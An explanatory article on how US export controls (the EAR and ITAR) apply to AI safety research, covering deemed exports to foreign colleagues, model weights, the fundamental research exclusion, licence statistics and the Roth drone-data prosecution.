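# Export controls and AI safety research: foreign colleagues, model weights and defence work

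## What counts as an export when researchers share AI work

Export controls are laws that restrict what people may send or disclose to other countries and to foreigners. In the United States they cover information as well as goods. An emailed file can be an export, and so can a conversation in a Boston laboratory if one of the people in the room is a foreign citizen. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems fail and how people might misuse them, often share unpublished models and code with colleagues of other nationalities. Most of that sharing needs no government permission. Whether a particular exchange needs it depends on a few definitions, most of which are older than the AI systems lawyers now apply them to.

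### Two sets of regulations

The Department of Commerce controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items, which also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls exports of weapons and related data and services under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) sets out the statutes, offices and lists behind the two systems. The citizenship rules in the last row of the table come from Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a glossary of export terms.

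| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Arms Export Control Act (1976) |
| Office in charge | BIS, Department of Commerce | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, Department of State |
| List of controlled items | Commerce Control List | United States Munitions List |
| Country that counts when a foreigner in the US receives information | The most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency | Every country of citizenship, past or present, and of permanent residency |

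An item that only the State Department controls is outside the EAR, so a researcher has to rule out the ITAR first. The Treasury Department separately runs economic sanctions, which restrict dealings with particular countries, companies and people.

The ITAR are much stricter about nationality than the EAR. A researcher who was born an Iranian citizen and later became Canadian counts as Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR, showing her technical data in the United States is an export to both Iran and Canada. The ITAR definition of export, which the legal reference site CustomsMobile reproduces, also includes performing a defence service for a foreign person, so help alone can be an export even if no file changes hands. Most safety researchers study general-purpose models, which normally come under the EAR.

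### Exports, reexports, transfers and deemed exports

Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including mailing a hard drive or emailing a file abroad. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country. Items of American origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, so a foreign institute that receives a US lab's code has to follow American rules when it passes the code on.

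A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the EAR treat as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, or any organisation not established in the United States. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, last updated before 2013, include students, scholars and tourists in this category. Release can happen through inspection or through a spoken or written exchange, so a foreign student who reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen has received it.

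"Technology" here means only the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Source code is a program as programmers write it. Object code, the form that a machine runs, does not count for deemed exports, but sending it abroad is still an export.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, don't fit any of these words neatly. They resemble software in that anyone with a copy can run and modify the model, but no programmer writes them. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of some advanced closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) on the Commerce Control List, under a code for technology. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed that control, which the agency had never enforced.

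Two other provisions of Part 734 affect anyone who keeps models on cloud servers. Sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if the material is end-to-end encrypted to a specified standard and not deliberately stored in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. But sending someone the password requires a comparable licence if the sender knows that doing so will release technology that the recipient needs a licence to receive.

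### The order of questions

An export can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, which is the government's permission for that particular export. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may go ahead without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. BIS's *Part 732* lists, in order, the questions an exporter works through to find out whether one is required.

An exporter first checks whether the item is subject to the EAR. Items under another agency's exclusive control are not. Published technology and software, meaning those already available to the public without restriction, are also outside the EAR, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for certain files that direct machines to make guns.

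If the item is within scope, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 5D002 for encryption software or 5E002 for encryption technology, where D marks software and E marks technology. Exporters may classify their own items or ask BIS, which has a duty to answer, but a wrong classification does not excuse exporting without a required licence. Items subject to the EAR that are not on the list fall into a catch-all category called EAR99.

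The exporter then checks the destination. The entry for a listed item gives the reasons for controlling it, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks these up in the Country Chart, a grid of reasons against countries, where an X means that the export needs a licence. For a deemed export, the relevant country is the foreign person's own. An unlisted item has no reason for control and so no column in the chart. Under Part 732, the exporter skips this step for unlisted items, which is why they usually don't need a licence.

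The exporter still has to check who will receive the item and what they will do with it, because restrictions on recipients and uses cover unlisted items too. If the checks so far indicate that a licence is needed, a licence exception may apply instead. An exception is a standing permission in the regulations to export under certain conditions without applying case by case. Since September 2025, for example, BIS has allowed unlisted items to go to Syria under the Syria Peace and Prosperity exception, provided that the recipient and the use are acceptable. Exceptions mainly waive licence requirements that come from the control list. Few apply to embargoed destinations, and none overrides a denial order, by which BIS takes away a person's or company's export privileges.

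### When an unlisted item needs a licence

Embargoes are the simplest case. BIS requires a licence for most unlisted items bound for Cuba, and its general policy is to refuse most applications. The Treasury Department administers a comprehensive embargo on Iran. BIS also counts North Korea, Syria, Crimea and the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine as sanctioned destinations. It requires licences for specified, otherwise unlisted goods bound for Russia and Belarus.

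Barred parties are harder for a laboratory to spot, because a visiting scholar's employer can matter more than their nationality. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. In its FAQs, the agency considered an Indian researcher on sabbatical from a listed organisation who wanted to join an American firm's training programme. Because he still worked for the listed organisation, the firm needed a licence to share any technology subject to the EAR with him, even technology that could otherwise go to India without one. Had he left that job, the firm would have needed a licence only for technology that the rules control for India.

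Some uses, including work on chemical and biological weapons, need a licence whoever the recipient is. For Americans this limit extends beyond the EAR's usual scope, so they may not knowingly support such work without a licence, even with published material. BIS can also notify a single company in writing that it needs a licence for exports that did not previously require one. Exporters call this an is-informed letter, and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, received one in June 2026.

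### What safety research needs access to

Safety researchers share model weights, training and testing code, test questions, records of a model's answers, and findings, such as a way to get past its safeguards. How much access they need to the model itself depends on their research method.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its answers. They record the numbers that pass through its layers as it runs, change some of them, and watch how the output changes, which they can't do with the output text alone. Fine-tuning tests usually require the weights too. The tester trains the model further, perhaps on a few hundred examples of harmful answers, and checks whether it still refuses dangerous requests. This is meant to show what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what anyone could do if the developer published the weights. A developer can run such training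 on its own machines at a tester's request, or return selected internal readings, but then the developer decides what the tester can try and see.

Most tests of capability and misuse need only remote access to the model. The tester sends questions or tasks over the internet and scores the answers. Testing whether a model will write working malware may take thousands of attempts, preferably on a version with its safeguards switched off, but the weights can stay on the developer's servers.

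Researchers can use any of these methods on open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, without asking the developer or BIS. For closed-weight models, they need the developer's agreement first. When a foreign researcher cannot access a closed model's internals, it is often because the company has chosen not to allow it, rather than because the law prohibits it.

### One lab, four acts of sharing

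Suppose a US safety lab has trained a model, keeps its weights private, and has found a way to defeat the model's safeguards. A doctoral student from India works at the lab on a student visa. A partner institute in Germany wants the weights and code for interpretability experiments. An outside evaluator in London will test the model remotely. The lab also has a paper to publish. No control list covers the model, the code or the finding, and none of the people or organisations is barred.

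When the student reads the lab's unpublished training code, the lab makes a deemed export to India, but it needs no licence because the code is unlisted. The lab also needs no licence for her to load the weights on a lab computer, though the reason is less certain. If weights are technology, she has received an unlisted export, and if they are more like object code, there has been no export. If she had a green card, the deemed-export rule would not apply to her.

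Her nationality would matter if she came from one of a few embargoed countries, and the rules differ among them. BIS requires a licence to release any technology or source code subject to the EAR to a Cuban national, unless an exception applies. CustomsMobile's *§ 746.9*, a copy of the Syria rule, exempts unlisted technology and source code released to Syrian nationals. BIS requires a licence to release "controlled technology" to Iranian nationals, but it is unclear whether that phrase covers unlisted technology, so a lab with an Iranian student would be wise to ask.

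Sending the weights and code to Germany is an ordinary export, and by default it too needs no licence. The lab should still check the institute against the lists of barred parties and ask how it plans to use them. Forwarding the weights from Germany to a colleague in Brazil is a reexport, and giving them to a company in Munich is an in-country transfer. Neither needs a licence while the weights are unlisted and the recipient and use are acceptable. If BIS later listed the weights, the new rule would apply to the copy in Germany the next time someone reexported or transferred it.

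The evaluator in London receives only the model's answers. Under BIS's long-standing view, this is not an export and needs no licence. BIS took that position on remote software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, provided that no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). However, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic treated remote access as a controlled release, which makes this default the least secure of the four.

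The paper is outside the EAR once the lab publishes it. Before then, the lab can send the manuscript to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers and conference organisers if it intends the contents to become public on acceptance. The fundamental research exclusion also frees research results from control as long as the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Some findings never come under the EAR. A score alone, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused, is hardly information necessary to develop, produce or use anything.

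The lab may well leave the method for defeating the safeguards out of the paper, because publishing it would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Under Part 734, technology or software from research results becomes subject to the EAR once the researchers decide to keep it restricted. If the method counts as either, emailing it to the German partner is then an export, but it needs no licence while the method stays unlisted.

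## Foreign colleagues in the laboratory: the deemed-export rule, 1979–2026

When the Indian student in the example above reads her lab's unpublished code, the lab is deemed to have exported it to India, even though the code never leaves the building. The Commerce Department wrote this rule into regulations in 1994, and Congress put it into a statute in 2018. The rule built on a Cold War argument that a rival gains more from American know-how than from American machines. Scientists had already fought that argument, and in 1985 they won a presidential policy that protected research meant for publication. University AI research still relies on that policy.

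### Know-how as an export, 1976–1985

In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States should focus less on guarding finished products and more on guarding design and manufacturing know-how, which a rival could use to build products of its own. The task force was chaired by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. Congress took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which defined technology as the information and know-how that can be used to design, produce or reconstruct goods. Under the regulations of the time, even a conversation with a foreigner inside the United States could be an export, but only if the speaker knew or intended that the information would go abroad.

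The controls affected scientists as early as 1980, when the government had the organisers of a California conference on computer memory withdraw invitations to scientists from the Soviet bloc. In 1981 the presidents of five universities, including Stanford and MIT, protested that officials were starting to apply export rules to teaching and ordinary research. In 1982 researchers withdrew more than 100 papers from an optics meeting in San Diego after the Defense Department objected. President Reagan ordered a review of the whole policy in the White House's *National Security Study Directive on US Technology Transfer Policy* (1983).

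By then a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, had studied how technology reached the Soviet Union. It found that a good deal of technology had got there by many routes, and that universities and open scientific communication were a minor route. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189, cites that finding and largely follows it.

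The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results ordinarily stay restricted for commercial or security reasons. The test therefore depends on what researchers do with their results. Research on a practical or even dangerous subject, such as how to break a model's safeguards, can pass if the researchers publish in the normal way.

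Under the policy, the results of research that passes stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work, and the funding agency should decide whether this is necessary before it awards the grant. This was meant to prevent a middle category of unclassified research that foreigners still may not see.

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a *Physics Today* editorial from that autumn, called the directive a milestone for which scientists had fought hard. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that academics had welcomed a text with a loophole. The directive's last sentence forbids restrictions on unclassified federally funded research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export laws. The directive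 also covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it never mentions export controls by name.

NSDD-189 is a presidential policy and does not override the export regulations, so a lab has to check the regulations to find out whether it needs a licence. In 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, argued that the policy excludes university fundamental research from export controls altogether, with no limits on who takes part. COGR was protesting because Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites, out of the Commerce Department's system. The policy has lasted. *Contract Accord 7*, UIDP's guide for universities and companies that sign research contracts, cites a Defense Department memorandum of May 2010 telling the armed services to follow it.

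### The 1994 rule and the attempts to change it

In 1994 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about knowledge and intent. From then on, releasing technology to a foreign national in the United States counted as an export to that person's home country, whatever either side planned to do with the information. Labs now had to find out a colleague's nationality instead of guessing whether the colleague would take the information home.

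The 1979 act lapsed the same year, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force for most of the next quarter-century. Its replacement, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The new act defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. BIS still decides which of those releases need a licence, but only Congress can now remove them from the definition.

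In a 2004 report, the Commerce Department's inspector general argued that the 1994 rule was too weak because BIS considered only a person's most recent citizenship. Someone born in a country of concern could therefore escape the controls by becoming a Canadian citizen. The inspector general wanted BIS to consider country of birth.

The inspector general also wanted to replace "and" with "or" in the definition of "use". Technology for the use of an item means information for its operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS reads the definition as requiring all six. A student who only learns to operate a listed instrument has therefore not received use technology. Under the proposed change, learning to operate it would have been enough, and universities would have had to check the nationality of every student who worked near such an instrument.

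BIS asked for comments in 2005 and received more than 300, many from worried universities. In 2006 it abandoned both proposed changes and appointed a Deemed Export Advisory Committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin. The committee reported in December 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose and that BIS should replace it. It proposed controlling far fewer technologies and letting organisations with good safeguards qualify as "trusted entities" with lighter licensing. In exchange, BIS would examine more closely the individuals who did need a licence, including where they had lived before and what ties they kept abroad.

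BIS did not adopt that scheme. It continued to license by item and by most recent citizenship. When it rewrote its definitions in June 2016, it put the citizenship test into the text of the regulations.

### The present text, step by step

A deemed export begins with a "release". Under § 734.15 of the EAR, looking at an item counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. Walking a visitor past a rack of listed processors is not a release if the visitor sees only metal boxes, but letting the visitor watch an engineer scroll through a listed design file may well be one.

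Under the EAR, a release to a foreign colleague counts as an export to the country where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. If a Chinese citizen later gains permanent residence in Britain, a release to her in Boston is an export to Britain.

The rule also applies abroad. If a German institute lawfully holds listed American source code and shows it to an employee from a third country, it makes a "deemed reexport" to that country. The 2016 rewrite added § 734.20, which exempts many regular employees of organisations that already have permission to hold the technology.

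Section 734.18 exempts end-to-end encrypted transfers because cloud services copy files across borders without anyone deciding to send them. The files must stay encrypted from the sender, or the sender's own secure network within one country, to the intended recipient or the recipient's own secure network within one country. No third party, including the cloud company, may have the means to decrypt them. The encryption must meet the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or be at least as effective, and the files may not be deliberately stored in embargoed countries or Russia.

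The encryption provision in § 734.18 helps with backups and email more than with research. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, so running one on a rented server in Singapore goes beyond what the provision covers. Encryption also makes no difference when a foreign colleague opens the file in the lab, because she is reading it unencrypted.

The deemed-export rule does not apply to most published material, which is outside the EAR. Section 734.7 defines "published" to include material available in a library, at an open conference, on a public website or through a subscription that anyone may buy. Posting material in a repository that admits only approved researchers does not qualify, nor does offering a download whose terms forbid sharing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), an author may send a manuscript awaiting publication to co-authors, reviewers, conference organisers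 and other researchers conducting fundamental research. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* say that research intended for publication counts as fundamental whether or not a journal accepts it.

### Results are free, inputs are not

The fundamental research exclusion is the EAR's version of the 1985 test. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the current text of § 734.8, defines such research much as NSDD-189 did, but adds mathematics and drops the federal funding requirement. It also doesn't mention universities, so a company or a non-profit safety institute can use the exclusion on the same terms as a university.

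The section excludes only the output of research from the controls. A note to its first paragraph says that the exclusion does not apply to technology or software released to researchers so that they can do the work. The University of Hawaii describes this to its staff as the difference between "output data" and "input data", and warns that information from a sponsor may have to stay with US persons even when foreign colleagues are free to see the results. *Fundamental Research*, guidance from SLAC, the national accelerator laboratory at Stanford, makes the same point about controlled technology used in the research.

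Suppose a chip company gives a university team unpublished design data, under a confidentiality agreement, for a study of whether AI hardware could report how its owners use it. The team's findings are outside the EAR because it plans to publish them, but the design data, which are on the Commerce Control List, are still covered because they are unpublished and didn't arise from the team's research. If the list requires a licence for the home country of a doctoral student on the project, she can't see the data until BIS grants one, and she may co-author the paper without having been allowed to read them.

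The confidentiality agreement keeps the data unpublished, which leaves them subject to the EAR, but it does not by itself make them controlled. Whether a licence is needed still depends on the control list, the country and the other checks. An AI developer's confidential notes on how it trained a model are usually unlisted, so a student from India or Germany could read them without a licence. The developer may still restrict access privately, either by refusing it or through a contract that bars the university from showing the notes to anyone the developer hasn't named.

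A project can lose the exclusion if its sponsor has the right to review papers before publication, depending on the purpose of the review. Section 734.8 allows a sponsor to check that a paper does not accidentally disclose proprietary information the sponsor supplied, and to review it to protect patent rights if the delay is only temporary. Federal scientists may go through their agency's review process. If the sponsor can refuse publication because it dislikes the findings, the researchers are no longer free to publish, and their results become subject to the EAR. LBNL, the national laboratory in Berkeley, tells its researchers that they also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of team members.

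The results qualify for the exemption again once all the restrictions have expired or the sponsor has lifted them. Government funders get somewhat different treatment. Their contracts may impose specific security controls, such as a right to withhold permission to publish or a ban on foreign participants, and the results become exempt when the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. A clause that only reminds the university to obey export law does not count as such a control.

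A safety team that finds a way around a model's safeguards will often agree to keep the finding confidential for, say, 90 days while the developer repairs them. Section 734.8 does not list this kind of delay among the permitted kinds of review. The team has a good argument that the work remains "intended to be published" if it chose the delay itself and still means to publish everything. If the developer imposed the delay as a condition of access, the argument is weaker, and any technology in the finding may be subject to the EAR until the 90 days are up. Such technology would usually be unlisted, so the team could still discuss it with most foreign colleagues without a licence. A lab that wants to avoid the question can write a fixed end date into the agreement and keep the final decision on publication.

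### Visa forms and university compliance

Many employers first encounter the deemed-export rule on an immigration form. To hire a foreign researcher on an H-1B, L-1 or O-1A visa, an employer files Form I-129 with US Citizenship and Immigration Services. Since February 2011, the form has required the employer to certify that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR. The employer must also certify either that it needs no licence to release technology to the researcher or that it will keep the researcher away from controlled technology until it has a licence.

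The employer has to sign the certification before the researcher arrives, so it has to predict what she will work on. Universities tend to send the hiring professor a questionnaire about equipment, sponsors and confidential data. The certification doesn't cover students on F-1 visas or exchange scholars on J-1 visas, who are a large group, because they don't need an I-129. The deemed-export rule still applies to them in the same way.

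Universities manage the rest unevenly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined nine universities for a May 2020 report and found gaps at some of them in risk assessment, training, internal audits and compliance manuals. The GAO partly blamed the government. The Commerce and State Departments had written their guidance mainly for companies, and university officials said it did not properly address their own problems, including what counts as fundamental research. The nine universities were not a random sample and are too few to show how common the gaps are.

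BIS has since given universities more attention, mostly through its enforcement staff. By the end of fiscal year 2023, it had assigned a special agent to each of 29 universities whose research it considered at higher risk, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

### Licence figures

BIS publishes counts of licence applications, but few of them separate out deemed exports. In one of the few breakdowns, its report for fiscal year 2002, BIS said it had approved 777 licences for China, 40 percent of them (about 310) for deemed exports. BIS later issued separate deemed-export statistics, and its *Deemed Export Licensing Archive* lists editions from 2014 on. As of April 2024, the newest edition on BIS's statistics page covered 2018 to 2022. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* has no separate figure for deemed exports and none by nationality.

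The totals, which combine goods, software, technology and deemed exports, look like this:

| Period | Applications | Approved | Denied | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2002 | 10,767 | 81% | 2% | not given |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | 2% | 38 days |
| Calendar year 2025 | about 30,500 | not given | not given | 62 days |

BIS returned most of the remaining applications without a decision. The slowdown seems to have come mainly before 2025, since the average for 2024 was already 60 days. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) links the slower pace under the second Trump administration to staff turnover and a long government shutdown, but these can explain only part of the slowdown. BIS notes that 62 days is still well within the law's 90-day benchmark.

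A Chinese colleague will probably wait longer for a licence than the average for all countries suggests. In fiscal year 2022, applications involving China took about 77 days, against about 40 for all applications, and BIS approved roughly 70 percent of the China applications, according to testimony that Shepardson reported for Reuters. Licences for close allies can also be slow in some fields. In the first half of 2025, licences for chip exports to countries such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days, according to chip-industry data cited in *Transport Topics*' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

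Licences are much harder to get for visiting scholars from organisations on the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS approved about two thirds of the 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese parties that it reviewed between 2018 and 2023. But from the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies in any country, for unusual situations such as closing down operations in a sanctioned country. A lab that needs a licence to share technology with someone still employed by a listed institute probably won't get one.

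For AI work, finding out whether a licence is needed may take longer than getting one. A lab that cannot tell whether its software is on the control list can ask BIS to classify it, and may learn that it needs no licence. In fiscal year 2023, BIS took an average of 201 days to answer these requests, more than five times as long as it took to process the average licence application.

The counts also leave out everyone who never applied. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that firms don't go to the expense of an application unless they expect approval, so a high approval rate partly reflects which cases they chose to submit. CSET's own figures exclude deemed exports, but the same reasoning applies to them at least as well. A professor who expects a four-month wait can avoid applying by giving the project to an American student, or by dropping the confidential data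 and designing a weaker study. The counts also miss cases where a lab shows listed technology to a foreign colleague without realising that it needed permission.

Surveys could fill some of this gap, but the evidence so far is thin. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 35 percent of companies (seven of 20) in a survey by the US-China Business Council named delays in deemed-export licences as a problem. Some described rejections they thought unjustified, trouble recruiting foreigners, and research projects they could not staff. The council represents firms with business in China that want easier licensing. The answers show that the problem exists in industry but not how common it is, and they don't cover universities.

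### Talent against leakage

The security argument for the rule is that a person who has learned how to make something can take that knowledge home, and customs checks cannot stop it. A licence requirement lets BIS and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review the recipient and the project before that happens. Although NSDD-189 supported open science, it said that Eastern Bloc intelligence services had made university and federal research a "small but significant target". Officials now make the same argument about China, whose government aims to remove barriers between civilian research and the military.

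Universities reply that the government can already classify dangerous research, and that licensing by nationality burdens many people to catch a few. They also doubt that campuses are the main source of leaks. The Corson panel's 1982 finding supports them on this point, but it concerned the Soviet Union, which had few students in American laboratories, while China has had many.

In October 2022 BIS imposed new licence requirements, aimed at China, on advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them, the field closest to AI. It left deemed exports out of those requirements, so an American chip company did not need a licence under the new rule to show the technology to its Chinese engineers in the United States. BIS and the other agencies had concluded that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that some foreign employees would unlawfully pass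 technology to China, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General in *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats…* (2024).

When BIS asked for public comments, most supported the exemption. Companies said licensing would interfere with recruitment and force them to remove experienced staff from their jobs. BIS kept the exemption and later included one for employees in its control on model weights.

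The inspector general did not dispute the choice but complained that BIS had not done enough to manage the risk it had accepted. The agency held workshops and seminars for the semiconductor industry and relied in part on companies to track what their foreign employees could see, reasoning that a leak could ruin a company or lead to prosecution. But it had no programme for checking whether the companies' internal controls worked. BIS at first declined to draw up a plan, but in August 2024 it agreed with the recommendation to act and promised more outreach to the companies concerned.

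The same auditors sampled 76 approved licences for exports to China and found none that officers had granted against the rules. This finding doesn't show how many leaks licensing prevented. Neither the inspector general nor BIS estimated how many leaks the exemption might allow or how many engineers American companies would lose without it. BIS's enforcement record provides little evidence on these questions, since most of the criminal convictions in its 2025 report concern physical goods such as guns and aircraft parts.

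## Defence AI under the arms regulations, 2004–2026

Under the ITAR, an American normally needs a licence to show a foreign colleague unpublished design data for a military drone, whatever the colleague's nationality. AI researchers have to follow the same rule when they build or test a model for a weapon. In 2008 a jury in Tennessee convicted a professor who had ignored it. BIS exempted the foreign engineers of American chip companies from its 2022 licence requirements because it judged their talent worth the risk, but the State Department makes no such general exemption for weapons work.

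### When AI work falls under the ITAR

The ITAR cover "defence articles", the items on the United States Munitions List, and related technical data and services. AI has no category of its own on the list. The law firm Hinckley Allen (2023) pointed out that the words "artificial intelligence" did not appear there, though an item that contains AI can still be a defence article. Many entries describe equipment by what it does. The entries below come closest to what AI developers build and are taken from *The United States Munitions List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as it stood in July 2026.

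| Category | Entries closest to AI |
|---|---|
| VIII, aircraft | Armed drones; flight controls that steer away from hostile threats without the operator's input; drone control systems with "swarming capability" |
| IX, training | Software that can simulate battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of weapons |
| XI, military electronics | Radar that recognises targets by their structure, at a resolution finer than 0.3 metres; ground sensors that detect and classify targets and form their own networks; software specially designed to analyse radio and other signals for intelligence |
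| XII, fire control and imaging | Fire control systems; imaging systems that use several wavelengths and automatically identify military targets |

Category VIII defines swarming drones as those that interact with each other without human input to avoid collisions and fly in formation. They must also be able to adapt in real time to changes in their "operational/threat environment" or, if armed, to coordinate their targeting. A program that keeps delivery drones apart could nearly meet this definition if it also reroutes them as conditions change. Most civil drones are under the EAR instead, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the licence rules for some of the less capable ones.

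Many entries cover only items that are "specially designed" for a military purpose. Under the definition, which CustomsMobile reproduces, software for use in a defence article counts as specially designed unless an exclusion applies. Exclusions include general-purpose software and software whose developers knew it would serve both listed weapons and unlisted products, but the developer has to prove either with documents from the time of development. A commercial language model doesn't become a defence article just because the Air Force buys a subscription, but a version that a contractor fine-tunes to choose targets for a particular missile very likely falls under the ITAR.

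Defense Department funding can also bring a project under the arms regulations. The munitions list covers aircraft, electronic systems and infrared imaging systems whose development the department funds, even if no other entry describes them. These entries don't apply if the contract identifies the item as intended for both civil and military use. A lab that takes defence funding for a dual-use project should therefore ask for this wording in the contract before signing.

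Technical data means the information required to design, build, operate, test or modify a defence article. It also includes software directly related to a defence article. Software includes algorithms, so the source code of a targeting model counts as technical data, and its weights probably do too. The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, so an ordinary lecture on why image classifiers fail needs no licence.

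### Nationality, publication and help

The ITAR, unlike the EAR, count every citizenship a colleague has ever held, so an employer who checks only a current passport can miss a relevant country. According to the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, an American university may disclose unclassified technical data to a foreign researcher without a licence if she is a full-time regular employee and lives permanently in the United States throughout the job. The university must tell her in writing not to pass the data to other foreigners. The exemption does not cover nationals of countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Iran. A researcher who gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian probably can't use it either, because the disclosure still counts as an export to China. Many doctoral students do not qualify because they are not full-time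 employees.

The research exemption is also narrower than the EAR's. It covers only fundamental research at accredited American institutions of higher learning, so a company or an independent safety institute can't rely on it. A university loses it by accepting restrictions on publication, or by taking government money with specific controls on who may see the results.

Information can also enter the "public domain" through, for example, bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. The list includes second-class mail but not websites, so posting a file online does not clearly put it in the public domain. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a law firm's briefing from March 2026, warns that an improper disclosure may itself be a violation. The safest route is to get the responsible government agency to approve the material for unlimited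 release.

The third difference is the control on "defence services", which include helping a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, to design, test, repair, modify or use a defence article, even a foreign-made one. If a British company asks an American safety researcher why its missile-guidance model picks the wrong targets, her advice can need the State Department's approval even if she draws only on published papers. A licence to export data does not by itself permit technical assistance, which usually needs a separate agreement approved by the department.

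According to Export Compliance Daily, the department's autumn 2024 agenda included plans to finalise a new definition of defence services, but the broad wording was still in force in February 2026. That wording covers help given to a foreign person, so a German researcher does not receive a defence service merely by advising an American lab. But she can rarely give useful advice without seeing technical data.

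### The professor and the drone project

John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, specialised in plasma, or electrically charged gas. He also owned a minority share in Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company that his former student Daniel Sherman helped run. In May 2004 the company won an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators to control the flight of small military drones, and Roth worked on it as a consultant. The company would design the actuators in the first phase, then test them in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft in the second.

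According to Judge Boyce Martin (2011) in *United States v. Roth*, Sherman then told Roth which defence budget line was funding the work, and Roth knew this meant that export controls applied. For the second phase, Roth signed a subcontract that acknowledged the controls and barred foreign nationals from the project.

Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. When Sherman objected to Dai, the group agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. But Dai got access to the company's weekly reports, and he worked with the Force Stand, a rig for testing the actuators and collecting data. Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian student, also had access to the rig, and Roth wanted him to take over when Dai finished his doctorate.

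Sherman objected again, so Roth went to the university for support. He told its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data were controlled, told him so by email and phone, and warned him not to take any second-phase material on his upcoming lecture trip to China. Dai then left the project.

In May 2006 Roth flew to China with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports, and a laptop. The laptop held a proposal to another Pentagon agency that included controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

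The FBI and Air Force investigators opened a joint investigation that month, according to Kidwell in *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*. A grand jury indicted Roth in May 2008. On 3 September a trial jury convicted him of one count of conspiracy, fifteen of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and one of wire fraud. Press reports give the total as 18, but the appeal opinion lists 17. In July 2009 a judge sentenced Roth, then 71, to four years in prison, Scientific American reported in *Tennessee physicist sentenced to 4 years for sharing drone plans*. Prosecutors never charged either student. The Iran Times described the case as the government's first use of the arms export act over technical data, rather than hardware, shared with foreigners at a college.

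Roth argued on appeal that his data could not be defence articles because the tests planned at that stage used a commercially available aircraft. The appeal court rejected this in January 2011. It held that the controls apply to every stage of a project whose final goal is a military drone, and that even the Force Stand was a defence article. Roth also argued that prosecutors had to show he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The judges held that prosecutors only had to show he knew his conduct was unlawful. A careless mistake, or an honest belief that the export was legal, would not have been a crime. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case later that year.

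The ruling on early stages probably matters most to AI researchers. A team testing a targeting model on a laptop may be handling technical data years before anyone installs the model in a weapon. The Force Stand is especially relevant to evaluators, since software written only to test a weapon's model could be a defence article for the same reason.

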